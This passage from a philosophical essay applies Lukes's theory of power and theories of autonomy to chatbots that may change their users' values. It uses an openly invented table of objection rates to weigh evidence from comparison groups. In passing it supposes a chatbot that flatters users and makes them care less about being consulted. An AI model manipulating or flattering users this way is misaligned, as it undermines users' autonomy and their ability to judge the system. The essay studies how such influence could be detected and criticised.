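Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds the test too weak, because a person fails it only if she is deeply alienated from the trait, not if she is only mildly uncomfortable with it. Quante also points out that the reflection can be hypothetical, in which case an onlooker may carry it out for her. The objection to Lukes then applies again, because the onlooker decides what she would have thought.

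### Asking people outside the influence

Other people can provide evidence that one person's reflection can't. In an invented example, researchers show the operator's notice to several groups and ask whether they object to what it describes.

| Who reads the notice | Share who object |
|---|---|
| People who have used the chatbot for two years | 20% |
| People randomly assigned to a version without the influence | 45% |
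| The two-year users, when researchers asked them before they started | 44% |
| Users of a rival chatbot | 43% |
| Members of a society that refuses to use chatbots | 85% |

Random assignment makes the second group the best comparison, better than Crenson's two towns, which differed in more than their steel companies. If chance can't explain the gap, at least a quarter of the two-year users have no objection because of the influence the notice describes. The comparison assumes that the second group has escaped that influence. If users talk to friends in that group, the friends' values may change too, and the gap will understate the effect.

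The gap doesn't show which group is right. School also changes what people object to, and we don't usually treat the unschooled as the better judges. Benton's question applies here too, because something other than this chatbot influenced the people in the second group. But their answers are still useful evidence about the chatbot's influence. A critic can use them to argue that the operator can't cite its users' contentment in its own defence, and the operator then has to defend the influence on its merits.

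If an operator does not want to withhold a better product from anyone permanently, it could release the product to groups in random order and use those still waiting as a comparison. This assumes that the change in values appears before the last group joins. A six-month delay would miss a change that takes ten years, and once everyone has the product, only records of what people said earlier remain for comparison.

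Recording people's views beforehand avoids relying on their memory. It also partly answers Benton, because the record contains what the man thought rather than an outsider's guess. But people learn things in two years, and nobody should have to live by the opinions they held at eighteen, so the old answers are a good reason to reopen the question but don't settle it. They also help only if researchers asked the right question, which is difficult when nobody has yet imagined the influence.

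The views of a rival chatbot's users are useful evidence only if their chatbot doesn't encourage the same attitude. That may not be true, since American readers judged nearly all the models in one large test to favour the same party. If every chatbot made people care less about being consulted, the rival's users would be as untroubled as everyone else. They also chose their chatbot, so they may have had different values from the start.

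The society that refuses chatbots is poor evidence of what the chatbot did, because its members were presumably suspicious of chatbots before they joined. They are still useful because they can publish, go to court and keep raising an objection for years after most people have lost interest.

Lukes's discussion of caste in India shows why such groups help. Untouchables at various times converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality, even though the lower castes could appear to an outsider to accept the hierarchy. The most notable case was a mass conversion to Buddhism under B. R. Ambedkar in 1956. They could convert because communities with other beliefs existed and would take them in. Protecting dissenters who reject chatbots would likewise mean making sure that people can get by without one, for example when they apply for a job or see a doctor. This would still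 depend on the dissenters' own leaders not having shaped their values just as thoroughly, and on the majority listening to them.

### How much independence a critic needs

None of these comparisons provides a value that nobody influenced, so none will satisfy someone who demands one. They can still help a critic judge a particular influence from outside it. Lukes argues that any claim that power has shaped people's desires must rest on a judgement distinct from those desires, and the table supports him. If everyone had used the chatbot since childhood, researchers would have only the first row, so they couldn't say that 20 per cent was low, and the people who objected might look like cranks.

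But people have always criticised their society's values with values they learned from it. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill described how Victorian education taught girls from early childhood that submission was their duty and their nature. Yet Mill also saw, as Lukes notes, that more and more women were aware of what was being done to them. Lukes believes that power over people's desires is only ever partly effective, and that people can consent to power while resenting how others use it.

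Christman's account of reflection suggests how such criticism is possible. People examine their traits one at a time, judging each in light of the others, so they never have to step back from all of them at once. The man who no longer minds that nobody consulted him may still hate flattery. If he notices that the chatbot flatters him, he may start to wonder how else it has been influencing him.

For most influences these two views are compatible, because a critic needs independence only from the influence in question. They conflict over an influence that reaches everybody and changes many values at once. If criticism requires an outside standpoint, nobody could effectively challenge such an influence. If criticism from within is enough, people could eventually find contradictions in what they had learned and object, though this might take generations or never happen. An operator can easily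 leave some people out when it first introduces a system, but it can't recreate an unexposed group once everyone has used the system for years.
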